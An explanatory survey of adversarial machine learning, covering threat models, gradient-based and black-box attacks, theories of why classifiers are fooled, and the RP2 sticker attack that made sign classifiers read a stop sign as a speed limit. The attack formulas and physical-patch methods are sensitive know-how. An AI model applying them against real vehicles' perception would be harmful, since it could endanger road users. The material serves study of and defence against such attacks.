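# The security limits of machine learning against adversaries, with self-driving cars as the main case

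## Why test accuracy says little about an adversary

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack systems that learn from data and how to defend them. It centres on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Researchers first encountered the problem in spam filters and have since found it in malware detectors, face recognition and the cameras of self-driving cars. The usual example is a stop sign altered so that a car's software mistakes it for a different sign. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, called this perhaps the most common scenario in the field.

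Engineers test a model by counting its mistakes on inputs that arrive by chance, so an accuracy of 99% or 99.9% applies only to inputs of that kind.

### From camera image to steering wheel

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, write it as $f:\mathbb{R}^n \to \{1,\dots,k\}$, where $n is the number of values in the input (for a picture, the pixel values) and $k$ is the number of possible labels. Training gradually adjusts the function's parameters, $\theta$, to lower a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, which is large when the output for input $x$ is far from the correct label $y$. Engineers hold back some of their labelled data as a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of these unseen, unaltered inputs that the model labels correctly.

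A picture of a street contains many things, so a car needs an object detector as well. A detector returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and the software typically drops every box that scores below a threshold. A hiding attack pushes a real object's score below that threshold, while an appearing attack produces a high-scoring box where there is no such object. Traffic sign recognition combines detection and classification, because the software has to locate a road sign and then identify which sign it is.

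The detector runs separately on each camera frame. Usually, a tracker then links the detected boxes across frames, so a sign visible for two seconds becomes one object with a position and a history, and an error in a single frame may have no effect. A planner combines the tracked objects with the map, the route and other sensor readings to choose a path and a speed, which a controller turns into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some newer systems combine several of these steps in one large network, but the steps are still useful for asking where an error enters and what might stop it. A wrong label does harm only if it lasts long enough for the tracker to keep it and the planner to act on it, so the number of misclassified frames can be very different from the number of dangerous drives.

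### Random error and chosen error

Test accuracy predicts future performance under an assumption that statisticians abbreviate as i.i.d. "Identically distributed" means that the inputs in use come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the inputs in the test. "Independent" means that one input carries no information about the next. When both hold, a few thousand test images are enough for a decent estimate of the error to come. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the quantity that ordinary training tries to make small as an expected loss:

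$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the natural source of inputs and labels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. To bring in an attacker, they let someone add a change $\delta$ to each input before the model receives it, choosing the worst change from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

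A common choice for $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all changes that alter no pixel by more than a small amount $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the first expression is the ordinary error rate, and the second is the share of inputs for which at least one change in $\mathcal{S}$ produces a wrong label. The first number can be close to 0 while the second is close to 1, because a model can label nearly every natural image correctly and still mislabel a slightly altered version of each one.

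The second number is also much harder to measure. Sampling estimates an average well, but finding a maximum over a vast set of changes requires a search, and an exact answer is usually computationally out of reach (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). Researchers therefore run the best attack they have and report the remaining accuracy, called robust accuracy, which a better attack may later lower. Random trials can't replace the search because they can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing even one failure, so the system would almost certainly look the same as one that never fails.

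Even the second formula favors the defender, as Goodfellow (2019) observed in *A Research Agenda*. The attacker chooses how to change the image, but the image itself is still drawn at random. Many real attackers can choose the image too.

### One error is enough

Suppose that a sign classifier errs on 1 input in 1,000 and that an attacker has a copy of it. The attacker runs 10,000 candidate pictures through the copy. The expected number of errors is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, and if the candidates are independent draws, the chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000. The attacker keeps one misclassified picture and from then on submits only that picture. A classifier with fixed parameters returns the same wrong label each time, so its error rate on the attacker's inputs is 100%, even though its accuracy on clean inputs is still 99.9%.

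Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and it involves no alteration of any picture. Goodfellow worked out what it costs when the search has to happen on the live system. With a natural error rate $r$, the first mistake takes $1/r$ tries on average, and over $m$ tries in total the error rate becomes

$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

If a classifier has a 2% error rate and an attacker gets 10,000 tries, the attacker needs about 50 tries to find a mistake and repeats it for the remaining 9,950, which brings the total error to roughly 99.5%. Keeping the total error to 5% would require a natural error rate of about 1 in 10,000. Even then, a longer deployment would raise the total error again, because the total error $\tilde r$ approaches 1 as the number of tries $m$ grows, for any natural error rate $r$ above zero. Random variation in the model's answers offers limited protection,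 because the attacker can find and keep using any input that the model gets wrong more than half the time.

Researchers disagree about what to do with this arithmetic. Gilmer and colleagues favoured lowering ordinary test error and shrinking the total volume of inputs on which a model errs. Goodfellow, a co-author, dissented in the same paper, arguing that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. He later suggested a model that keeps changing after deployment, which he explicitly offered as a line of research and not as a working defence. His argument holds wherever an attacker can keep trying inputs without risk or expense. Where each attempt carries either, a low error rate does deter attackers. His example is a guarded building with a face recognition system, where an intruder who tests one disguise after another at the door will probably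 be arrested. If the same system is on sale, though, the intruder can buy a copy and test disguises at home.

The calculation makes the attack look easier than it is in two ways. First, an attacker who wants one particular mistake has to search longer. If only one error in a hundred is useful, the expected search in the example grows from 1,000 candidates to 100,000, which is still a small job for a computer. The second obstacle is harder to overcome. A printed object in front of a moving camera never produces exactly the same pixels twice, so a mistake on a stored image may not recur on the road.

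### Accidents and attacks

Engineers distinguish safety, which is protection against unintended harm, such as a crash caused by low sun or snow hiding a sign, from security, which is protection against deliberate harm. The same wrong label can cause either kind of harm, but the input that triggers it may appear at very different rates. For accidents, the rate depends on roads and weather, so a manufacturer can estimate it by driving and can reasonably accept a failure that needs a one-in-a-billion coincidence. In an attack, the rate depends on how often the attacker can produce that input.

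Carlini and colleagues note that if a powerful adversary tries to make a system misbehave and cannot, this is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't make it misbehave either. But millions of uneventful miles are not strong evidence that a car can withstand an attacker, because nobody was choosing the inputs to make the car fail.

Many methods that harden a model against small malicious changes also raise its error on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want that trade-off in a stop sign classifier. They reproduced a comparison in which a hardened image classifier was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, which would be an extraordinary rate of sabotage for a road sign. However, the comparison weights all errors equally, and an error caused by an attacker may do far more damage than a chance one.

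### The parts of a threat model

A claim that a model is secure means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and who moves first. Carlini and colleagues consider a threat model necessary for doing science, since without one a claim about a defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

An untargeted attack aims to make the model return any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the model must return the specific label the attacker chose. Some attackers need only one kind of error. For example, a malware author wants malware to be classified as harmless, and gains nothing if a harmless program is classified as malware.

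A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can't see the model's internals but can often submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume a white-box attacker. Their advice follows Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography that a system may depend on a secret key that its owner can easily replace, but should never depend on keeping its design secret.

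Most of the mathematics assumes that an attacker can make only small changes to an input. Gilmer and colleagues laid out a wider range, from changes that no human could notice, through changes that preserve the content, to any input at all. They looked for a real system whose attacker would have to keep changes unnoticeable and could not find a compelling one. Accuracy under attack can depend heavily on which changes are allowed, as their test of a handwritten-digit classifier shows. Mądry and colleagues had trained it to resist small changes, and it kept an accuracy of more than 89% against the strongest attacks they tried within that limit. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background of each image, by as much as they liked, and left the digit legible, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused misclassification, after a median of 6 tries.

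An attack's success rate therefore cannot be interpreted without its threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the world, makes this point. A patch that makes a robot fumble its task and a hidden trigger that steers it along a path the attacker chose are different risks, so a 90% success rate for one is not comparable to a 90% success rate for the other.

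*Order of moves.* Write $L(\theta,\delta)$ for the defender's loss when the defender picks the model $\theta$ and the attacker picks the attack $\delta$. Then it is always true that

$$\max_{\delta}\,\min_{\theta}\, L(\theta,\delta) \;\le\; \min_{\theta}\,\max_{\delta}\, L(\theta,\delta)$$

On the left the attacker commits first and the defender replies; on the right the defender commits first. The defender does at least as well by moving second, because it can respond to what the attacker has already done. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attack that ignores the model is just another source of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and retrain. The defender has no such opportunity when the attack is computed from the finished model. A carmaker that ships a fixed model has moved first, and anyone who buys the car can study the model. A software update lets the carmaker move again,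 but the attacker can then respond to the update.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Researchers first measured this advantage in spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own gains and losses. Their filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were unrelated. It missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in one collection. When a simulated spammer who knew how the filter worked could add up to 20 innocent-looking words to each message, the filter missed all 481. They then changed the filter to estimate how likely it was that each message was more obvious spam that had been padded this way. The spammer was not allowed to respond to the change, and the filter missed 93.

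That recovery depended on the spammer not expecting it. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, the filter's score kept swinging between two values and never settled. The filter learned to treat the words the spammer used in one round as suspicious in the next, so the spammer dropped them. Once the filter no longer treated those words as suspicious, the spammer used them again.

In the 2004 game, each side knew the other's costs and the spammer knew the filter exactly. Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge in *Adversarial Learning* and showed how an attacker could learn enough about a simple filter to get past it. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) then classified attacks more generally in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* They distinguished attacks that corrupt the training data from those that probe a finished model, attacks on one chosen input from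 those where any success will do, and attacks that get something past the system from those that cause so many errors that its owners switch it off. They also warned that an attacker who knows the type of learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes to work out its state. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still classifies attacks in much the same way, by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

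These early filters were mostly linear, meaning that they added up weighted evidence, and many researchers hoped that more complex models would be harder to fool. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did much to end that hope in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which also gave adversarial examples their name. One of their networks for handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%. They searched for the most damaging small change to each training image and reduced the network's accuracy on those images to 0%, with an average distortion of 0.058 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Random noise of almost twice that size, 0.1, caused the same network no errors. Even when they added so much noise that people could hardly read the digits, a classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes too faint to notice also made a leading image network of the time label a series of photographs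 as ostriches.

Szegedy and colleagues pictured the errors as pockets in the space of images. Random sampling around an image hardly ever lands in one, but a directed search finds them easily. Other researchers were struck by how faint the changes were, and for years they concentrated on small perturbations. This focus was partly a distraction from security. As Serban and colleagues remark, a model cannot distinguish a slightly altered input from a heavily altered one, so a spammer who rewrites half a message defeats the filter just as much as one who changes three letters.

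## How attackers find inputs that a classifier gets wrong

An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which changes to a picture will most increase the model's error. This usually takes only seconds on an ordinary graphics card, and is more efficient than trying random pictures until the model gets one wrong.

### Following the gradient

Attacking a neural network takes almost the same calculation as training it. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters $\theta$, which is how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and uses it to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$, which has one entry for each pixel value. Brightening a pixel value slightly raises the loss if its entry is positive, and darkening it slightly raises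 the loss if its entry is negative. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network.

The attacker also needs to measure the size of a change. Serban and colleagues list three common measures. $L_0$ counts how many values changed, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance between the two images, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. The budget $\epsilon$ limits $L_\infty$, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in a standard digital image.

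For a small change $\delta$, the loss behaves almost like a straight line:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$$

Under an $L_\infty$ budget, each pixel value has its own allowance, so the last term is largest when every value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient entry. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

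$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Earlier attacks relied on a slow optimisation for each image. This single step, with a budget of 0.25, made a simple linear classifier get 99.9% of altered handwritten digits wrong, though people could still read them. A neural network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A budget of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, was enough to make a leading image network of the time label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

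The straight-line approximation gets worse as the image moves away from its starting point. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit. Attackers often repeat the search from several random starting points, since one run can get stuck. Mądry and colleagues based their method for training resistant models on this attack, and researchers still use the attack as a standard test.

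For a targeted attack with target label $t$, the attacker reverses the sign of the step and lowers $L(\theta,x,t)$. With a picture of a stop sign, $t$ could be "speed limit". (An attack on a real sign also has to survive printing, distance and viewing angle, which makes the search harder.)

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, ran 100 steps of the targeted version against a common image network that had ordinary training. They used images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 94.1% of clean test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 66.5% with a budget of 1/255 and to 3.7% with a budget of 3/255.

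### Why thousands of tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows most clearly how such small changes can matter so much. Suppose that it computes a score $w^{\top}x$, multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. Adding $\delta$ to the picture changes the score by $w^{\top}\delta$. If there are $n$ values, and the weights have an average size of $m$ (ignoring their signs), the most damaging change moves the score by

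$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\epsilon m n$$

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so $n$ = 3,072. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one value moves the score by at most about 0.0003. But if the attacker increases every value that has a positive weight and decreases every value that has a negative one, each change raises the score, and together they raise it by about 0.96.

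Now let a coin toss decide whether each value goes up or down by 8/255. About half the contributions cancel the other half. The average effect is zero, and the typical effect, measured by the standard deviation, is

$$\epsilon m\sqrt{n}\approx 0.017$$

The chosen change therefore moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random change of the same size, and 55 is the square root of 3,072. Suppose the classifier reports a stop sign whenever the score is above zero, and a picture scores 0.5. Random changes will nearly always leave the score between 0.45 and 0.55, while the chosen change takes it to −0.46. A random change could lower the score that much only if all 3,072 coin tosses happened to lower it.

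The gap widens with the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the ratio becomes 388. The absolute change in the score also depends on the weights, which may well be smaller in a model with more inputs. If the weights shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that random noise has the same effect at every image size, the effect of the chosen change still grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. It stops growing only if the weights shrink as fast as $1/n$.

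Real classifiers show the same contrast. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the sign attack, which is the worst possible change within the budget for a linear model, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also tried to protect a neural network by adding random noise to its training images, but this helped little because random changes mostly cancel out. When the noise raised or lowered each pixel by the full budget, the network got 86.2% of the attacked images wrong, compared with 89.4% without the noise.

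### Attacks without the model's internals

An attacker without access to the target model's internals can't compute its gradient, but can use another model's instead. In a transfer attack, the attacker obtains or trains a substitute model for the same task, runs a white-box attack on it, and uses the resulting images against the target. This requires a suitable model or enough data to train one. The attacker doesn't need access to the target before the attack, although a few trial runs on it would help to discard images that don't work.

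Transfer can be very effective between similar models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks that differed only in their random settings and averaged their answers. The group misclassified 91.1% of images designed to fool all twelve together and 87.9% of images designed to fool only one of them, so the other eleven provided hardly any protection. Less similar models share fewer errors. An ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the images designed to fool a larger network that had trained on adversarial examples. These figures come from tests on handwritten digits and don't predict how often an attack would transfer to a production car, whose model and camera the attacker may know little about.

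If the target answers questions, the attacker can work on it directly. Suppose that it returns a confidence score along with each label. The attacker can raise one pixel value slightly, submit the picture, lower the same value, submit it again, and compare the scores. With $h$ for the size of the change and $e_i$ for a picture that is 1 at value $i$ and 0 everywhere else, this gives an estimate of one gradient entry:

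$$\frac{L(\theta,x+he_i,y)-L(\theta,x-he_i,y)}{2h}$$

Estimating one full gradient for a CIFAR-10 image this way takes 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 queries, and fifty steps take more than 300,000. Attackers can use fewer queries by changing many values at once in random directions, but the estimate is then noisier.

If a system returns only a label, the attacker can start with a picture that already gets the label they want, such as a real speed limit sign, and gradually change it towards a picture of a stop sign, keeping only the changes that preserve that label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reviews this method, called the boundary attack, along with zeroth-order optimisation and a hybrid in which the attacker trains a substitute model on the target's answers.

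Query attacks need many tries and a reliable way to read the classifier's output. An online image service easily provides both. A car is harder to query because it usually reveals the output through a dashboard symbol or its behaviour, and testing a new picture may mean driving past a new sign. An attacker who owns the car could try to extract its software or feed images straight into its computer, but that takes skill and equipment that a transfer attack doesn't need.

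### Nearly linear networks

Attackers can carry out any of these attacks without knowing why the errors exist, but defenders need to know because the cause determines what they would have to change and what they would lose by changing it.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave too much like linear classifiers. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because they are easier to train, so many small changes to the input should add up to a large change in the output, as they do in a linear classifier. This explains why a single step along the gradient works, why random noise of the same size usually doesn't, and why plain linear models have the same weakness. The weakness of linear models is also evidence against blaming the complexity of deep networks. When Goodfellow and colleagues changed an image of a digit steadily along the attack direction, they found wrong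 answers across one long, continuous stretch rather than in the small pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had pictured.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain transfer, in which a change that fools one network tends to fool others. They argued that networks trained for the same task end up resembling the same linear classifier. When a neural network and a linear model both misread an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A much less linear model agreed with the neural network in only 54.3% of such cases. The researchers accepted that linearity did not explain all the shared mistakes.

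*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the claim more directly. Many networks compute functions made of linear pieces joined at creases. The paper reports that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, and that a path in the attack direction crosses more creases than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the linear explanation, in which the network is exactly linear around each image. The paper goes further and concludes that the assumption behind the explanation is false, but a function can have many creases and still slope the same way overall, and the sign attack needs only the overall slope.

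The linear argument also implies that attacks need smaller changes on larger images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested this on sets of images made to isolate the effect of resolution. In one set, as the resolution rose from 64 to 400, the average squared change per pixel needed to cause any error fell by a factor of 15, and the change needed to produce a chosen wrong label fell by a factor of 26. The study also found that real images violate the assumptions some theorists have used to derive unavoidable errors from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. It left open whether the cause lies in the geometry, the data or the networks.

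### Fragile features that really do predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0$$

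It is robust if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A feature can be useful for predicting labels without being robust to small changes in the input. For example, a faint texture that people can't see might be slightly more common in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs. Ordinary training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the label, so the model learns to treat the texture as evidence for "cat". An attacker can then add the texture to a photograph of a dog, and the model will respond to it because it really does predict "cat" in ordinary photographs.

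To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a new label for it, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary model gave it that label. They then recorded the new label as the correct one. To a person, the images looked like ordinary dogs labeled "cat" and ships labeled "frog". The researchers trained a new model on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

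| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The new models had learned to recognise real dogs and ships from images whose labels nearly all contradicted what was visible, so the tiny alterations must have carried information that also holds for ordinary photographs. The last row shows a more demanding test. With random labels, visible features could still give the model a small amount of correct information. In the last row, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so a model that relied on visible shapes would have learned to misclassify every test image. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

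Fragile features may also explain transfer. Models trained on similar data learn the same features, so an attack on those features works against all of them. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, the designs that learned most from those images were also the ones that the original attacks fooled most often.

Their companion experiment has held up less well. They rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by an attack-resistant model, and reported that ordinary training on those images produced a resistant model. When Crawford and colleagues tried this, the new model resisted very small changes, with 42.2% accuracy at a budget of 3/255, but at 8/255 its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the resistant model that had supplied the features.

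### Errors that belong to one model

Some adversarial examples use no such features. Crawford and colleagues, following an earlier experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, searched for changes that would fool one network without changing the answers of identically trained networks. When they relabelled the altered images and trained new models on them, the models scored 11.3% and 7.8% on CIFAR-10, about what guessing would give. The changes had exploited quirks of one network and contained almost nothing that another could learn.

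These errors were also fragile. After small random crops, rotations, flips and colour shifts, 85.7% of the images went back to their original label, while ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time.

To find out how common each type is, Crawford and colleagues checked whether a successful attack on one network also changed the combined answer of four others trained in the same way. With a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks barely affected the others. That share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The researchers had to choose a cut-off for "barely", and they expect a continuous range between the two types. Still, the trend matters for attackers who can't see the target model and have to work on a substitute. The smallest possible change to a picture will often exploit a quirk of the substitute, so it is unlikely to transfer to the target or survive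 a shift in the camera's view. A somewhat larger change is more likely to exploit features that the models share.

### Features that share directions

The most recent accounts look at how a network stores what it has learned. Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in that space. A network usually needs more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and activating one feature slightly activates others. Researchers call this superposition. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $a_i$, and each direction has length 1, then the reading for feature $j$ is

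$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^{\top}v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. In an ordinary image, few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features in a combination that natural images never produce, chosen so that their interference all has the same sign. These small contributions add up to a large one, just as small pixel changes do in a linear classifier.

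Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks in which they could control how features overlapped. They used the overlapping directions to calculate the most damaging change to an input before running projected gradient descent. The calculated change and the one the attack found had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When they gave the network one dimension per class, so that no overlap was necessary, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

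Their experiments also give a more specific reason why attacks transfer. When the inputs were unrelated, each network arranged its features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs shared a strong pattern, every network arranged its features in nearly the same way and 98% transferred. This fits well with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which shared data makes models vulnerable to the same attacks. Stevinson and colleagues add that the attack depends on which features a network has packed close together.

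The evidence from realistic image networks is weaker. When the researchers compressed the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two dimensions, the overlap between classes predicted the pattern of an attack very well (a correlation of 0.89), but the network labelled only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten dimensions, clean accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Heavy weight decay, a common training technique that keeps parameters small, raised the correlation to 0.79 without deliberate compression. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary.

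Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that overlap between features may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their small networks, more overlap made attacks more damaging, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. They suggest that overlap could also explain the relabelling experiment, because the alterations would contain mixtures of features that are useful on ordinary images, but they did not test this. They could not adjust the overlap in a full-sized image network to see whether its resistance to attacks changed, and they had to infer the amount of overlap from how well a second network could break the first one's activity into separate features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, likewise describes the evidence from deep networks as more indirect than the evidence from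 small ones.

If Gorton and Lewis are right, making a network resistant to attack involves a tradeoff that better training can't entirely remove. A network can hold far more features than it has dimensions because the features share directions, so a network that avoided the resulting interference would have to hold fewer features or be much larger.

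## The stop sign read as a speed limit sign

The attacks described so far edit an image file, so the classifier receives exactly the pixel values the attacker chose. Someone trying to fool a passing car can change only what its camera photographs, and most changes that work in a file fail on a real sign.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) presented Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), a method for calculating changes that still fool a classifier in the physical world. They put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier labeled it a 45 mph speed limit sign. The tests did not involve a self-driving car, so they do not prove that stickers can fool one.

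### Why a digital change fails on the road

Much of the difficulty in attacking a stop sign comes from distance. A US stop sign is about 76 cm wide. To a camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, it is about 830 pixels wide from 5 feet away, 104 from 40 feet and 17 from 250 feet. At 250 feet each pixel covers more than 4 cm of the sign, and the camera blends any finer pattern into a single colour. An attack that depends on fine detail can therefore work only when the car is close. Viewing angle and light matter too, since a sign seen from 60 degrees to one side looks half as wide, and sun and shade shift all its colours.

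Eykholt and colleagues list three more obstacles. Digital attacks usually alter the whole picture, but a real attacker controls only the sign and can't predict what will appear behind it. Changes of one or two brightness steps may be too faint for a camera to register. Printers can produce only some colours, and they reproduce even those imperfectly.

### One pattern for many views

RP2 is a targeted gradient attack with extra terms to deal with these obstacles. It searches for the pattern $\delta$ that minimises

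$$\lambda\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\Big[L\big(\theta,\;x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta),\;t\big)\Big]$$

where $t$ is the target label, such as "Speed Limit 45".

$M$ is a mask, a grid with a 1 wherever the attacker may print and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the pattern by the mask keeps it on the sign and shapes it like stickers or graffiti, which most people expect to see on signs and ignore. To choose where to put the stickers, the researchers first searched the whole sign with an $L_1$ penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes and tends to concentrate them in a few places. They then put sticker-shaped masks over those places and searched again with an $L_2$ penalty. A higher $\lambda$ penalises large changes more heavily, which makes the pattern subtler and the search harder.

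NPS stands for non-printability score:

$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\;\prod_{p'\in P}|\hat p-p'|$$

$R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the pattern, and $P$ is the set of colours the printer can produce. For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies that colour's distances from all the printable colours. If the colour exactly matches a printable one, that distance is zero, so the product is zero. Colours far from anything printable add a large penalty.

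The last term makes the pattern work from many viewpoints. $X^V$ is a collection of views of the sign: real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, plus computer-made variations in cropping, brightness and position. $T_i$ bends the pattern to fit view $i$, so if the sign is tilted in the photograph, the pattern tilts with it. The search looks for a pattern with a low average loss over all the views. Suppose one detail lowers the loss by 3 in a close-up but raises it by 1 in each of four other views. On average it raises the loss by 0.2, so the search drops it. The search would keep a detail that lowers the loss by just 0.5 in all five views.

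Anish Athalye and colleagues developed the same averaging idea at about the same time and called it expectation over transformation. They used only simulated distortions, while Eykholt and colleagues also used real photographs because simulations can miss physical effects.

### Fifteen camera positions and a drive

The researchers built two classifiers as targets for their attacks. They trained the first, LISA-CNN, on the 17 most common signs in a US collection, and it labelled 91% of test images correctly. They trained the second, GTSRB-CNN, on a German benchmark in which they had replaced the German stop signs with US ones, and it labelled 95.7% correctly.

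For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. A position counted only if the classifier correctly read an unaltered sign from the same spot. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a smartphone on a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign and drove towards it along a straight road at up to 20 mph. They ran the classifier on every tenth frame. In both tests, an attack succeeded when the classifier returned the speed limit the attacker had chosen, 45 for the first classifier and 80 for the second.

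| Classifier | Alteration to the stop sign | Stationary positions | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Full-size printed poster | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Stickers resembling graffiti | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | – |
| LISA-CNN | Stickers resembling abstract art | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN | Stickers resembling abstract art | 12 of 15 (80%) | 87.5% |

Results varied more between individual views than the totals suggest. The graffiti stickers failed five times, four of them at 5 feet, and worked every time from 15 feet onwards. The art stickers succeeded against LISA-CNN from every view, but at 5 feet and 45 degrees the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of only 37%, against 31% for "Stop". GTSRB-CNN's confidence was much higher, both when the attack worked and when it failed. It gave "Speed Limit 80" a confidence of 98% from 15 feet straight ahead, and "Stop"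 90% from 15 feet and 15 degrees to the side. RP2 minimises an average, so the attack can easily still fail from particular views.

The method also works on other objects. A printed alteration to the arrow on a right-turn sign made LISA-CNN classify the sign as a stop sign from 11 of 15 positions. Stickers made a standard image classifier label a microwave as a phone in 9 of 10 photographs and a coffee mug as a cash machine in 10 of 14.

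All of these attacks were white-box. Eykholt and colleagues argued that an attacker could reverse-engineer a car's model closely enough to carry them out, but they left black-box attacks as an open question. They also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had in the pictures RP2 used. When they repeated the sticker test with partly random crops, the share of pictures that received the chosen speed limit fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. Still, 90% and 100% of the pictures, respectively, received some wrong label, and a car that fails to recognize a stop sign may be dangerous even if it doesn't read the speed limit the attacker chose.

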